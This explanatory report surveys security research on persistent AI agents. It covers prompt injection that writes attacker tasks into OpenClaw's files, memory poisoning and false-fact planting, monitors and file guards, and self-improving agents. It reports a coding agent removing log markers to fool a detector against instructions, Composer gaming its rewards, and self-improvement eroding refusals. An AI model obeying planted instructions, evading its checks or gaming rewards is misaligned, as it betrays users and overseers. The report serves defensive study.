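The other team reached much the same result without a chat channel. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the security company HiddenLayer in which a user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page. The page contained hidden instructions, written to resemble the markers OpenClaw uses for the model's own reasoning. The agent followed them and ran a script from the attackers' server without asking the user for approval.

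The script added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md for the agent to check the attackers' server for new tasks every 30 minutes and carry them out. This used OpenClaw's own scheduler instead of the Windows task that Zenity had used, so there was less for the user to find. In one test, the agent sent the attackers all the access keys that the user had stored for other services.

McCauley and colleagues compare this design with "write xor execute", a long-standing computer security rule that lets a program either change a piece of memory or run it as instructions, but not both at once. OpenClaw breaks the equivalent rule for agents because the model can edit text that later becomes part of its system prompt. The researchers recommend putting these files behind a barrier that the agent cannot bypass, and having the user approve changes to its skills, tools and system prompt.

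### How often this works

Both attacks were demonstrations, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often it would. Neither team reported a success rate. MITRE (2026) added HiddenLayer's attack to its catalogue that month and rated poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration as "demonstrated". It rated attacks through malicious skills as "realized", meaning they had already happened outside a laboratory.

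Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, measured how often attacks succeeded against a version of OpenClaw from March. They ran the real program in isolated containers and tried 60 attacks on its memory and settings with each of five models. Some attacks came through documents or emails and others through malicious skills. They checked whether the changes to memory and settings survived a restart and whether they affected a later, harmless conversation.

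The attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time with GPT-5.1-Codex and 76.7% with GPT-5.4, but only 10% with Claude Opus 4.6. These results contradict Zenity's suggestion that changing the model would make little difference. Newer models may well do better. But even at a 10% success rate, an attacker who can send a hundred documents has a good chance that one will work.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) gives a more reassuring account. Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his OpenClaw assistant, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and trick it into revealing a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none got the secret. His only special precaution was a short list of rules in the prompt, including one against the assistant ever changing its own files because of an email.

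This is decent evidence that a good model with clear instructions is hard to fool. But the participants were after a secret, and an agent that would never reveal a password might still agree to add a helpful-looking task to its list. The strangers did affect the assistant's memory: after about 500 emails, it wrote there that it was probably facing a coordinated security exercise. The note was correct and probably useful, but it was based entirely on outsiders' messages. A program monitoring the memory file would have recorded the agent writing to it after reading strangers' emails, which also happens in a successful attack.

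### What OpenClaw has changed

The most relevant fix came in version 2026.4.23. OpenClaw gives the agent a tool for changing the program's settings. Before then, it protected the sensitive settings with a list of forbidden changes, but as developers added features, they created new settings that nobody put on the list. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that a misled model could therefore make lasting changes to command execution, network connections and the operator's own policies.

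The developers replaced the list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones. The agent can now use this tool to change only a few prompt and model settings and the rules for when it responds to mentions in group chats. This is a much better design because any overlooked setting is now blocked by default. It should also stop the agent from using the tool to add an attacker's chat channel, which was the first step in Zenity's attack.

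However, the repair covers only the settings tool, which HiddenLayer's script never used. An agent that can run any command on the computer may be able to edit a settings file directly. The agent can also still edit SOUL.md and HEARTBEAT.md, which the templates allow by design. OpenClaw can run the agent's tools in a sandbox, but when McCauley and colleagues tested it, users had to turn this on themselves.

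OpenClaw also added commands in March for creating and checking backups. According to Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), the November release, 2026.11.3, improved credential isolation. This should limit what a hijacked agent can steal.

Other changes have given outsiders more ways to reach an agent. OpenClaw's release notes explain that since September, agents with the right tools can by default read other agents' conversations, including those of other users. Instructions that an outsider plants in one conversation could therefore reach several agents. The project advises users who don't trust each other to run separate copies of OpenClaw's central program. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the new version lets an owner decide who may read or join a shared session, but that its developers warn these controls are not a security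 boundary.

Hermes, a competing agent, checks its SOUL.md for signs of prompt injection before loading it, according to its maker, Nous Research. This may catch crude attacks, but it seems less likely to catch a polite line asking the agent to read a certain web page every morning, since a user might have asked for that.

### Guards that also block the owner

If the model follows a hidden instruction to edit the agent's self-state, the operating system still has to write the edit to disk. Chen and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia investigated whether the operating system could protect the self-state at that point. They used a simplified version of OpenClaw running on Linux.

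The study included 55 attack runs. In 35 of them, malicious text led the model to make a lasting change to its files. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the harmful operation directly under the agent's account, for example by deleting a file or making it unreadable. They compared the attack runs with 60 ordinary runs, which repeated 20 tasks three times each. The tasks covered programming, research, system administration and general office work.

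The researchers first tried to protect the agent's main memory file against six kinds of change. Marking the file read-only stopped the agent from overwriting it, adding to it or emptying it. But the agent owned the file, so it could give itself write permission again. Transferring ownership to the administrator prevented this, but the agent still controlled the folder, so it could delete the file or replace it with another.

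Only the three strongest guards blocked all six changes: a flag that makes a file unchangeable, and AppArmor and Landlock, two Linux systems that restrict what a particular program may do. The same three also blocked the operator's approved update.

For example, suppose the paper-buying assistant's owner tells it to remember "Prefer Supplier A where possible." The next day, a web page tricks it into remembering "Prefer Supplier B where possible." Each line is 33 characters long. A typical file guard checks only which account is writing, which file it is writing to, and how much text it adds, and these are the same in both cases.

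Let ℓ be the legitimate edit, a the attacker's edit, and π(x) the facts about an edit x that the guard considers. Here

π(a) = π(ℓ)

so for any rule D that depends only on those facts,

D(π(a)) = D(π(ℓ))

The guard must allow both edits or block both, and a stricter rule would not help, because the guard lacks the information to tell them apart. A more elaborate guard could detect that one line names A and the other names B, but it would still need information about which supplier the owner wanted.

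Some attacks don't overlap with legitimate work in this way. If an agent never has a good reason to delete its memory file, a guard can safely block deletion. Attacks are harder to stop when they misuse a power the agent needs for its work.

### Alarms that go off during ordinary work

An operator could instead allow every edit and look for suspicious ones afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested several detectors, including these six:

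| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks caught | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| AIDE | Any change to a self-state file | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Operations that match a list of rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual connections between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
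| Size and timing, adjusted for the type of work | Edits of unusual size or at unusual intervals | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART | A pattern learned from the size and timing of edits, among other clues | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

STIDE's perfect score against attacks means very little because it also flagged nearly everything else, including 26 of the 28 ordinary runs in which the agent left its self-state alone. AIDE flagged only the runs in which the agent had updated itself, so it detects changes regardless of who wanted them.

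CART tied with one similar method for the fewest false alarms, and it caught more attacks than that method did. But it works only on edits with a measurable size, which excludes attacks such as locking a file, so it could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks. It caught 15 of those, or 27% of all 55.

Its false alarms would still be a nuisance. If an attacker succeeds in one session out of 1,000, a detector that flags 5% of ordinary sessions will raise about 50 false alarms, and CART would more likely than not miss the real attack. After investigating 50 harmless edits, an owner will probably not look closely at the next one. The 5% is uncertain because it comes from only 20 different tasks.

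The size-and-timing detector did slightly better when it was told what type of work the agent was doing. Its false alarms fell from 10 to 7, and it caught 20 of the 23 attacks it could assess, up from 19.

The researchers could also use the logs to identify the altered file and the program that altered it in all 21 attacks they checked. They could do the same in all 21 harmless runs of the same tasks, so this did not distinguish attacks from ordinary work. In eight of the attacks, the malicious text had arrived in a message or over the network, so there was no file to trace it back to. An owner who already suspects an edit can use the logs to find out when it happened and what else the agent did around that time.

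### Backups the agent cannot reach

Backups can undo an attack even if the operating system doesn't recognise it. The researchers kept theirs under a separate account, out of the agent's reach. These backups survived an attempt to destroy them and restored the files exactly after all eight types of attack tested.

The owner has to find a clean copy, and restoring it discards everything the agent has legitimately learned since. Across 236 ordinary sessions, the agent typically changed one self-state file per session, but it averaged about two in system administration and almost none in programming. An owner who discovers in June that someone altered a busy agent in March must either lose three months of updates or read through them one by one.

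SeClaw, a security-focused variant of OpenClaw, audits the agent's memory and can restore it to an earlier state. Niu and colleagues found that these features lowered the success rate of the memory attacks they target by only about one percentage point, averaged over five models. If the audit misses an attack, nobody has a reason to restore the earlier memory.

### Making each self-update a separate decision

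Chen and colleagues propose that permission to write files should no longer allow an agent to change itself. Each self-update would need separate authorisation. They suggest three ways to do this: a trusted program that makes the changes on the agent's behalf, a set period in which updates are allowed, or different permissions for different parts of the self-state. They did not build or test any of them.

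With a trusted program, an update might go like this:

1. The agent asks to add a line to HEARTBEAT.md. Its own account can read the file but has no write access to it.
2. The trusted program, which runs under a different account, shows the owner the exact line.
3. If the owner agrees, the program saves the old version, makes the change and records who approved it.

This supplies information the file guards lacked, because the owner knows whether to prefer Supplier A. The saved versions would also make it easier to undo one bad edit without losing the good ones.

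The owner has to see the actual text of an edit before approving it, because a misled agent could describe a malicious edit as routine maintenance. The approval also can't come through just any connected chat channel, since the attacker in Zenity's demonstration owned one and could have approved the changes. The trusted program needs to be properly separate from the agent. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that all four controlled file access with the same privileges they used to process incoming text. An attacker who takes over such an agent may be able to take over its file controls too.

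Even a perfect version would protect only the agent's future behaviour. Zenity's attacker, for example, could still have deleted the employee's files during the first session, and the remote-control program would have remained on the machine whatever happened to SOUL.md.

### How much convenience this would cost

People use OpenClaw because it learns their preferences and works while they are busy or asleep. In the 236 ordinary sessions, the agent wrote to its self-state 1.28 times per session on average. If every write needed approval, someone with 20 sessions a day would have to approve about 26 changes a day. Most people would soon start approving them without reading, as programmers do with coding assistants. The agent also could not record anything overnight while the user slept.

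The burden looks much lighter if the owner has to approve only some kinds of change. A user who wants a wittier agent may rewrite SOUL.md a few times in the first month and then leave it alone. OpenClaw advises users who want a stable personality for their agent to keep this file short and save its earlier versions. New chat channels are rarer still. Recurring tasks change more often, but usually because the user has just asked for one and is there to confirm it. An unexpected 3 a.m. request to add a task, right after the agent has read a web page, would stand out.

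Requiring approval for these three kinds of change could have interrupted both demonstrations, because Zenity's attacker needed a new channel and a new identity file, and HiddenLayer's needed a new recurring task. A determined user can get some of this protection today by locking SOUL.md and HEARTBEAT.md with one of the three strong guards and unlocking them when necessary. The lock would also block legitimate updates, but this hardly matters for a file that changes twice a year.

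Users whose agents improve their own working instructions after every mistake, as the AGENTS.md template encourages, would lose more, because those improvements would have to wait for review. A daily review might be a tolerable compromise, since a lesson about formatting spreadsheets can usually wait until evening. The delay would most affect people who use an agent to manage other software and expect it to reconfigure itself as it works.

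SeClaw has narrower permissions than OpenClaw and fewer settings for an attacker to change. This alone ruled out six of the ten attacks on settings that Niu and colleagues tried. However, users lose some flexibility, and they can't install skills that bring their own plug-ins. The gains also depended on the model. With GPT-5.4, the success rate of attacks on memory and settings fell from 76.7% on OpenClaw to 30% on SeClaw, but with Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 10% to 31.7%. An operator should therefore test the protected agent with the model it will use.

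Ordinary memory is the hardest part to protect this way. The agent writes to it constantly, and asking permission for every note would remove much of the benefit of having memory. If the owner locks the identity file and the task list but lets the agent take notes freely, the notes become an outsider's obvious next target.

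## Instructions planted in an agent's long-term memory

In 2026 several research groups showed that text from a web page or document could enter an agent's memory during one task and change its behaviour in later tasks, when the source was no longer in its context. Companies were already trying this to get agents to recommend their products.

### How a web page becomes a memory

During a session or at its end, the model or a separate program picks out what seems worth keeping, often shortening it to a note such as "The user prefers window seats." Some agents also store lessons from earlier tasks to do better on later ones. When the user makes a new request, the system looks for relevant notes and adds them to the prompt. It may drop old notes to save space, though *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) observes that agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction.

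The writing step can be expressed as

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, C_t)

where M_t is the memory after session t, C_t is everything the agent read and wrote in that session, and U is the process that updates the memory. Any web page the agent visited is part of C_t. Its author therefore supplies some of the input to U without having write access to the memory.

Many systems find relevant notes by converting the request and each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picking the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. This method selects notes by topic, regardless of who wrote them.

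Outside text becomes a standing instruction when the agent saves it to long-term memory. Suppose the paper-buying assistant visits Supplier B's website, which says that firms like its owner's always choose Supplier B. While the page is in the prompt, the prompt also shows where the claim came from. If the assistant then stores "The firm prefers Supplier B", next month that note will look exactly like one the firm's manager dictated. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a summary can lose the suspicious wording and the source but keep the action the attacker wanted.

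### The "Zombie Agents" experiment

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attack with two phases. In the infection phase, an agent visits the attacker's web page during an ordinary task, and its normal memory update stores the attacker's instructions. In the trigger phase, the user asks for something unrelated, the stored text returns to the prompt, and the agent carries out the instructions, for example by sending private data to an outside server. The attacker needs no access to the model, the memory or the user's account.

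The researchers tested Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash with two kinds of memory. A sliding window keeps only the most recent text, up to a fixed length. Retrieval memory stores entries in a database and fetches those that seem relevant. The sliding-window agents did 3 tasks that led them to the attacker's page and then 20 unrelated ones. The retrieval agents had a database of 3,000 entries and did 300 tasks involving the attacker's page before the 20 unrelated ones. The researchers ran each test three times and averaged the results.

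The researchers measured the attack's success rate as the share of the 20 later tasks in which the agent carried out the malicious command. They also tracked whether the instructions were still in the sliding window, how many copies were in the database, and how often the agent retrieved one.

Ordinary prompt injections disappeared once the sliding window filled up, but the zombie instructions remained throughout. In retrieval memory, the zombie attack left about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent fetched 50 entries, about 23 were malicious.

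The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its history word for word, about 12% when it first rewrote the history as reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it condensed the history into lessons. Yang and colleagues argue that this doesn't count as a defence because some malicious instructions still become permanent rules. Some do, but rewriting or condensing the history still greatly reduces the attack's success rate, and many agents already do it.

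The retrieval result also depended on 300 visits to the attacker's page. The paper includes two case studies of infection from a single visit, in which a medical assistant leaks patient records and a shopping assistant buys from a fraudulent store, but it gives no success rates for them.

Three defences that changed the prompt left the attack's success rate above 60%. One of them put markers around web content and told the model not to obey anything inside them. Retrieved memories were outside the markers, so this defence did not cover an instruction that had already moved from a web page into memory.

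### Why an entry can outlast summarising and deletion

A summary is meant to keep whatever will be useful later, and an instruction that looks like a working procedure seems useful. Summarising removes a lot of clumsy malicious text, but the malicious text that remains is short and reads like something the agent learned for itself.

In the sliding window, the stored instructions sent the agent back to the attacker's page during each task, so a fresh copy arrived before the old one dropped out. This works only while the agent can reach the page, so blocking the page would stop the instructions from being renewed. In the database, the attackers had linked copies of the instructions to many common topics, so the agent was likely to retrieve one whatever the user asked.

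An agent can also create new copies of a planted instruction by acting on it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted text once and followed it through later tasks in five memory systems. When an agent obeyed the text, it often recorded what it had done, creating a second memory with the same effect. With an attack tuned to one system, A-MEM, about 63% of the later sessions that retrieved any planted content retrieved at least one of these agent-written memories. Deleting only the original entry would have left them in place.

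How well the attacks worked depended heavily on the memory system. Tuned attacks affected 46% of later tasks with Letta but 9% with Graphiti, which retrieves short facts about how things are related and so often omits the planted text. In a further test that mixed different kinds of work and filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations before the attack, the planted text affected at most about 5% of later tasks, and none with Letta. An assistant with a long history may therefore be harder to steer than a new one. But with another system, Memora, the attack in this test still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

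### False facts about the user

In *Hidden in Memory*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied a quieter attack that they call sleeper memory poisoning. A document leads the assistant to store a false fact about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain address. Unlike the zombie instructions, which apply to every task, the false fact has no effect until the user brings up a related subject, perhaps weeks later.

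The researchers measured each stage separately. They used 700 pairs of documents and false facts to test storage, and 400 of the facts to test what happened in new conversations. The table gives the results for false facts meant to change an agent's actions, when the model wrote its own memories and a separate model chose which to recall.

| Model | Stored the false fact | Recalled it for a related request | Acted on it once recalled |
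|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The range in the last column, 60% to 89%, is a share of recalled memories, although the conference listing for *Hidden in Memory* describes it as a share of stored memories.

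False facts meant to change only what the assistant said were easier to plant. The models stored between 64% (Claude) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of them. When a request was related, the assistants recalled 90% to 95% of the facts and acted on 42% to 85% of those they recalled. Unrelated requests rarely triggered either kind of planted memory.

The models differed most in how often they stored the false fact. Claude usually refused to store it, but acted on it more often than not once it was in memory, so the best time to stop the attack is before the fact is stored. Some of the difference between models came from the software around them, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false facts in a set-up that imitated Claude's or Gemini's.

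The researchers also tried the attack on live websites. It planted the false fact in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. They chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that real products were vulnerable, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

### What fades and what lasts

In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, another ICML paper, Wang (2026) planted false facts, preferences, instructions and personas (styles of speaking) in models' prompts and tools. All 20 models in the main comparison adopted some of this content, at rates from 20% to 100%. Larger models were not reliably safer.

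Those rates measure how readily a model accepts planted content. To measure how long the content lasted, Wang tested only four models, all fairly old, over 10 or 20 turns of a single conversation. The results therefore apply to what happens after a memory enters the prompt, and don't show whether the memory would survive in storage.

Planted preferences lasted without weakening on all four models: Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini, and two Qwen coding models. Instructions also lasted on the models that adopted them, but the Qwen models never did. Personas faded on three models but grew stronger on GPT-4o-mini. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini rejected false facts, while the Qwen models came to accept them. The conference abstract of *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* states more broadly that personas last and that false facts correct themselves, but Wang's revised paper no longer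 makes either general claim.

In the 20-turn test, three of the twelve combinations of model and content showed no effect at first but showed one in every run by the end. A check immediately after the attack would have missed these effects. Each combination had only five runs, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Wang explains that preferences last because a model's own knowledge can contradict a false claim about France's capital, but not a claim that its user likes Python. This seems plausible, and advertisers could benefit from preferences that last.

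### Companies that want to be recommended

Microsoft examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to plant instructions in an AI assistant's memory. The prompts came from "Summarize with AI" buttons and contained requests to remember a firm as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some prompts included whole paragraphs of marketing copy for the assistant to store. Free tools let a website owner add such a button easily.

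Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. The attempts varied in effect between assistants and over time, and some no longer worked on Microsoft's Copilot. The count is good evidence that companies want to influence assistants this way, but weak evidence of how many users received biased advice.

These firms are foreign operators in a small way, since they want another person's assistant to help them sell. A state-funded news outlet could use the same kind of button to make itself an assistant's preferred source. The user might then get daily news summaries that relied heavily on that outlet, with no obvious sign that anything had changed.

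### Recording where a memory came from

One defence is to label each memory with its source, or provenance. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that the system must permanently set the label when it writes the memory. Otherwise the agent could lose the label when it summarises the text, or a trusted tool could repeat an outsider's claim and make it look trustworthy. Even a correct label might not help with the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because their links fill in a request that appears to come from the user.

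A system can use these labels to rank trusted memories higher. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, a memory product that Karunanidhi's company develops. The attack added 360 plainly worded false statements, about 1.2% of all the memories, and cut the accuracy of answers from 85% to 30%. In simplified form, Aegis ranks each memory by

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust

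where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. An untrusted memory ranks above a trusted one if its lead in similarity is greater than 0.7·w_t/w_s. Under the default weights, w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, the necessary lead was 0.175. The false statements closely resembled the questions and led by 0.32, so the defence had almost no effect.

Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raised the necessary lead to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%. But the new weights also excluded useful information. When Karunanidhi ran no attack but labelled the memories containing the correct answers as untrusted, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. This would be a serious problem for an agent that does research on the web, because much of what it learns comes from strangers. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories can be untrusted, but has not tested the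 idea.

The label may be more useful when the agent is about to act. *Memory Provenance Laundering* proposes a firewall that keeps each memory's source and checks it when the memory supplies details for a tool call. The paper-buying assistant could then use a note from Supplier B's website to compare products, but not to decide which supplier gets the order.

### Treating memories as data

An agent could also treat everything it remembers as information and never as a command. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a similar separation when the model stores memories, marking outside documents as untrusted and warning the model not to form memories from them. When the documents contained false facts meant to change what the assistant said, GPT-5.4 stored 16% of them instead of 99.4%, Claude and Gemini stored none, and DeepSeek still stored 68%.

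An automatically refined warning worked better on several models, and the assistants could still save memories when users asked them to. But when the researchers adapted the attack to this warning, Kimi's storage rate rose from 6% to 65%.

Treating memories as data would help against the zombie instructions, which are commands, but much less against the statement "The firm prefers Supplier B". An assistant that treats this statement purely as a fact about its user will still order from Supplier B.

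### User review and expiry

Most major assistants let users see and delete their stored memories. Microsoft recommends doing this, and occasionally clearing the memory after clicking suspicious links. Pulipaka and colleagues did not systematically test review, correction or deletion, so their work gives no estimate of how many false memories users would catch. A user would probably notice a memory about a company they had never heard of, but could easily miss a small change to a real preference. Showing each new memory and its source when the assistant saves it would make false memories easier to catch than in a long list read months later.

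Expiry limits the damage from planted entries that the user misses. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested small models whose limited memory forced them to keep discarding their least valuable entries. When usefulness alone determined an entry's value, attacks succeeded about 80% of the time, because a planted entry can look very useful. Taking the entry's origin into account as well reduced this to zero. In a test where planted entries did get into memory, their presence fell to a fifth of its original level within three rounds, while genuine entries stayed. Some attacks succeeded again when attackers could forge an entry's origin.

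An assistant could let memories from outside sources expire unless the user confirms them. Deleting memories purely by age would be cruder, because it would also remove facts that still matter, such as a user's peanut allergy.

### Checks at writing and at retrieval

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 50% for memory attacks on two agents, and finds that existing defences against prompt injection do not solve the problem. Karunanidhi's results help explain why. The screening in Aegis caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a standard test but none of the 360 false statements, because the text of a false statement, such as a wrong count of someone's playlists, doesn't show that it is false.

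A second check, made when a memory is retrieved, can catch some of the planted text that the first check missed, but it should run outside the conversation that contains that text. In Wang's tests, asking GPT-4o-mini to check its own answer in the same conversation made no difference, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the check. A separate call to the model, without the planted text, reduced that text's effect by 20% to 79% across eight models. Comparing answers with an outside reference worked better still, but an operator often has no such reference for a user's preferences.

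These checks also run when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations containing no planted text. Filtering for suspicious phrases blocked nothing. The provenance check also blocked nothing, but this was not a real test of it because every message was treated as coming from the user. A model that looked for suspicious messages before storing them blocked 0.4%, and one that judged memories at retrieval withheld 2.2%. None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Running all four used 4.5% more tokens.

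That overhead is small, but Bhowmik did not test whether the defences would stop an attack. The retrieval check also withheld at least one memory for about 15% of questions, and an audit of 50 withheld memories found good reason to withhold only two. The checking model received the whole message and the sender's identity at the writing stage, but only a short note at retrieval, without the original message or the user's question. Storing the source alongside each note would give the retrieval check more information.

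## Agents that improve themselves

An agent that keeps notes may get better at its job as a side effect, but developers design self-improving agents to do so. These agents revise their own memory, tools, code, workflow or weights, and keep the revisions that seem to help. An outsider who can influence what counts as an improvement may be able to redirect such an agent without giving it any instructions.

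### How the loop works

In the simplest version, the agent proposes a change to itself, the changed agent tries some test tasks, and the change stays if the score rises. Then the loop starts again. In symbols, the loop adopts a new version c′ in place of the current version c if

S(c′, D) > S(c, D)

where D is the set of test tasks and S is the score. The ideas for changes usually come from E, the agent's stored experience of earlier work.

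Suppose the paper-buying firm lets its assistant improve its own purchasing rules. The firm tests each version on 100 past orders and gives one point whenever the assistant picks the offer that the manager thinks best. The current version scores 80. A version that prefers Supplier B where possible scores 62, so the loop rejects it. Supplier B could change this result in three ways without touching the assistant's files:

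- **The score.** Supplier B persuades the firm to add half a point whenever a supplier confirms an order within a minute, which only Supplier B does. The current version picks B in 2 of the 100 orders and the new one picks it in 90, so the scores become 81 and 107. The loop adopts the new version.
- **The test data.** Supplier B donates 40 sample orders in which its own offer really is the best, for reasons that the current rules overlook. The current version gets 8 of these right and the new one gets all 40. The totals are now 88 and 102 out of 140, and the new version wins again.
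- **The experience.** Supplier B fills the assistant's records with accounts of smooth deliveries, so the assistant keeps proposing rules that favour B. Each proposal is worse than the current rules but has a 5% chance of passing by luck. After 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrote its own program. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would change itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version relies on tests instead.

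The system began with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an earlier version, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version analysed the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system then tested the result. It kept every version that still ran and could edit code, including some that scored worse than their parents, because a poor version sometimes led to a very good one later.

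The share of tasks the agent solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The model's weights stayed the same. The gains came from changes to the program around the model, such as more precise editing tools and a routine that made several attempts and had a model choose the best. The gains also carried over to a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

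In another run, the researchers asked the system to stop the model from making up test results without running any tests. To detect this, they had the agent's program add special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. If the model's own text contained the markers, it was imitating a tool. After only two modifications, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers from the log, against its instructions to leave them alone. The detector could then no longer catch the model if it made up results.

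The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when they didn't hide it. But the hidden check depended on a log the agent could edit.

The researchers' main safeguards were to run everything in isolated sandboxes with time limits, let the agent change only its own Python code, and record which version came from which. They monitored the changes and found no sign of malicious behaviour. They also prevented the agent from changing the archive or the rule for choosing parent versions, and did not use the resulting agents for real work.

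### Successors in 2026

The original system used a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite that procedure as well. Their system improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, and its gains in coding matched those of the original system. Improvement methods it developed for papers and robots also helped it improve at grading mathematics. The underlying models and the tests were still fixed, as was the method for choosing parent agents in the main experiments.

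Scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% and 78.3% for two 2026 systems on a 60-task version of SWE-bench. The systems used different models, so the scores don't show which self-improvement loop works better. Most self-improving agents change between tests, but Live-SWE-Agent revises its own tools while working on a problem, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

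A model can now also edit its own weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, access to a copy of its weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a limited number of test runs. They blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out which weights to change. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points. The original model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, and had written the same sentence 549 times on one problem. Fixing this produced part of the gain.

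Before the model submitted an edit, the researchers' program tested the edit on reserved problems that the model could not read. The model then decided whether to submit it, and withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 9-billion-parameter model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Each session started from the original weights, so improvements did not yet build on one another. The model also needed someone to give it access to its weights, which a deployed model normally doesn't have.

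Products already use milder forms of self-improvement. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens of conversation, converts users' behaviour into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks the new version for serious regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor runs this loop, so the model does not change itself, but users' behaviour determines how it changes. Someone with enough fake users could in principle push Composer in a chosen direction, though they would be competing with a very large number of real ones.

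Composer gamed its rewards too. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so it learned to make them on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a research preview of a feature called "dreaming". A scheduled process reads an agent's past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and useful habits, and rewrites the agent's memory. It can also combine lessons from several agents. The developer can review the changes first or let the process make them automatically.

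| System | What changes | Who runs the loop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Researchers | Experiment |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its improvement procedure | Researchers | Experiment |
| Self-edited Qwen3.5-27B | Weights | Researchers | Experiment |
| Composer | Weights | The vendor | Deployed |
| Dreaming | Memory | The vendor, on the developer's terms | Research preview |

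### When improvement makes an agent less safe

A self-improvement loop that rewards only good performance can damage qualities it doesn't measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this "misevolution" and looked for it in the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of its steps).

The researchers could use the same test, a set of 160 requests to write malicious software, for three of the four. The table shows how often each system refused.

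| What changed | How it changed | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on problems it had set itself | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Memory | An agent stored strategies from three rounds of programming work | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | A program optimised the steps for coding over 20 rounds | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The practice tasks were ordinary programming problems. In the workflow case, the optimised version made three attempts at each task and picked the best. It tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful one when the request was to write malware.

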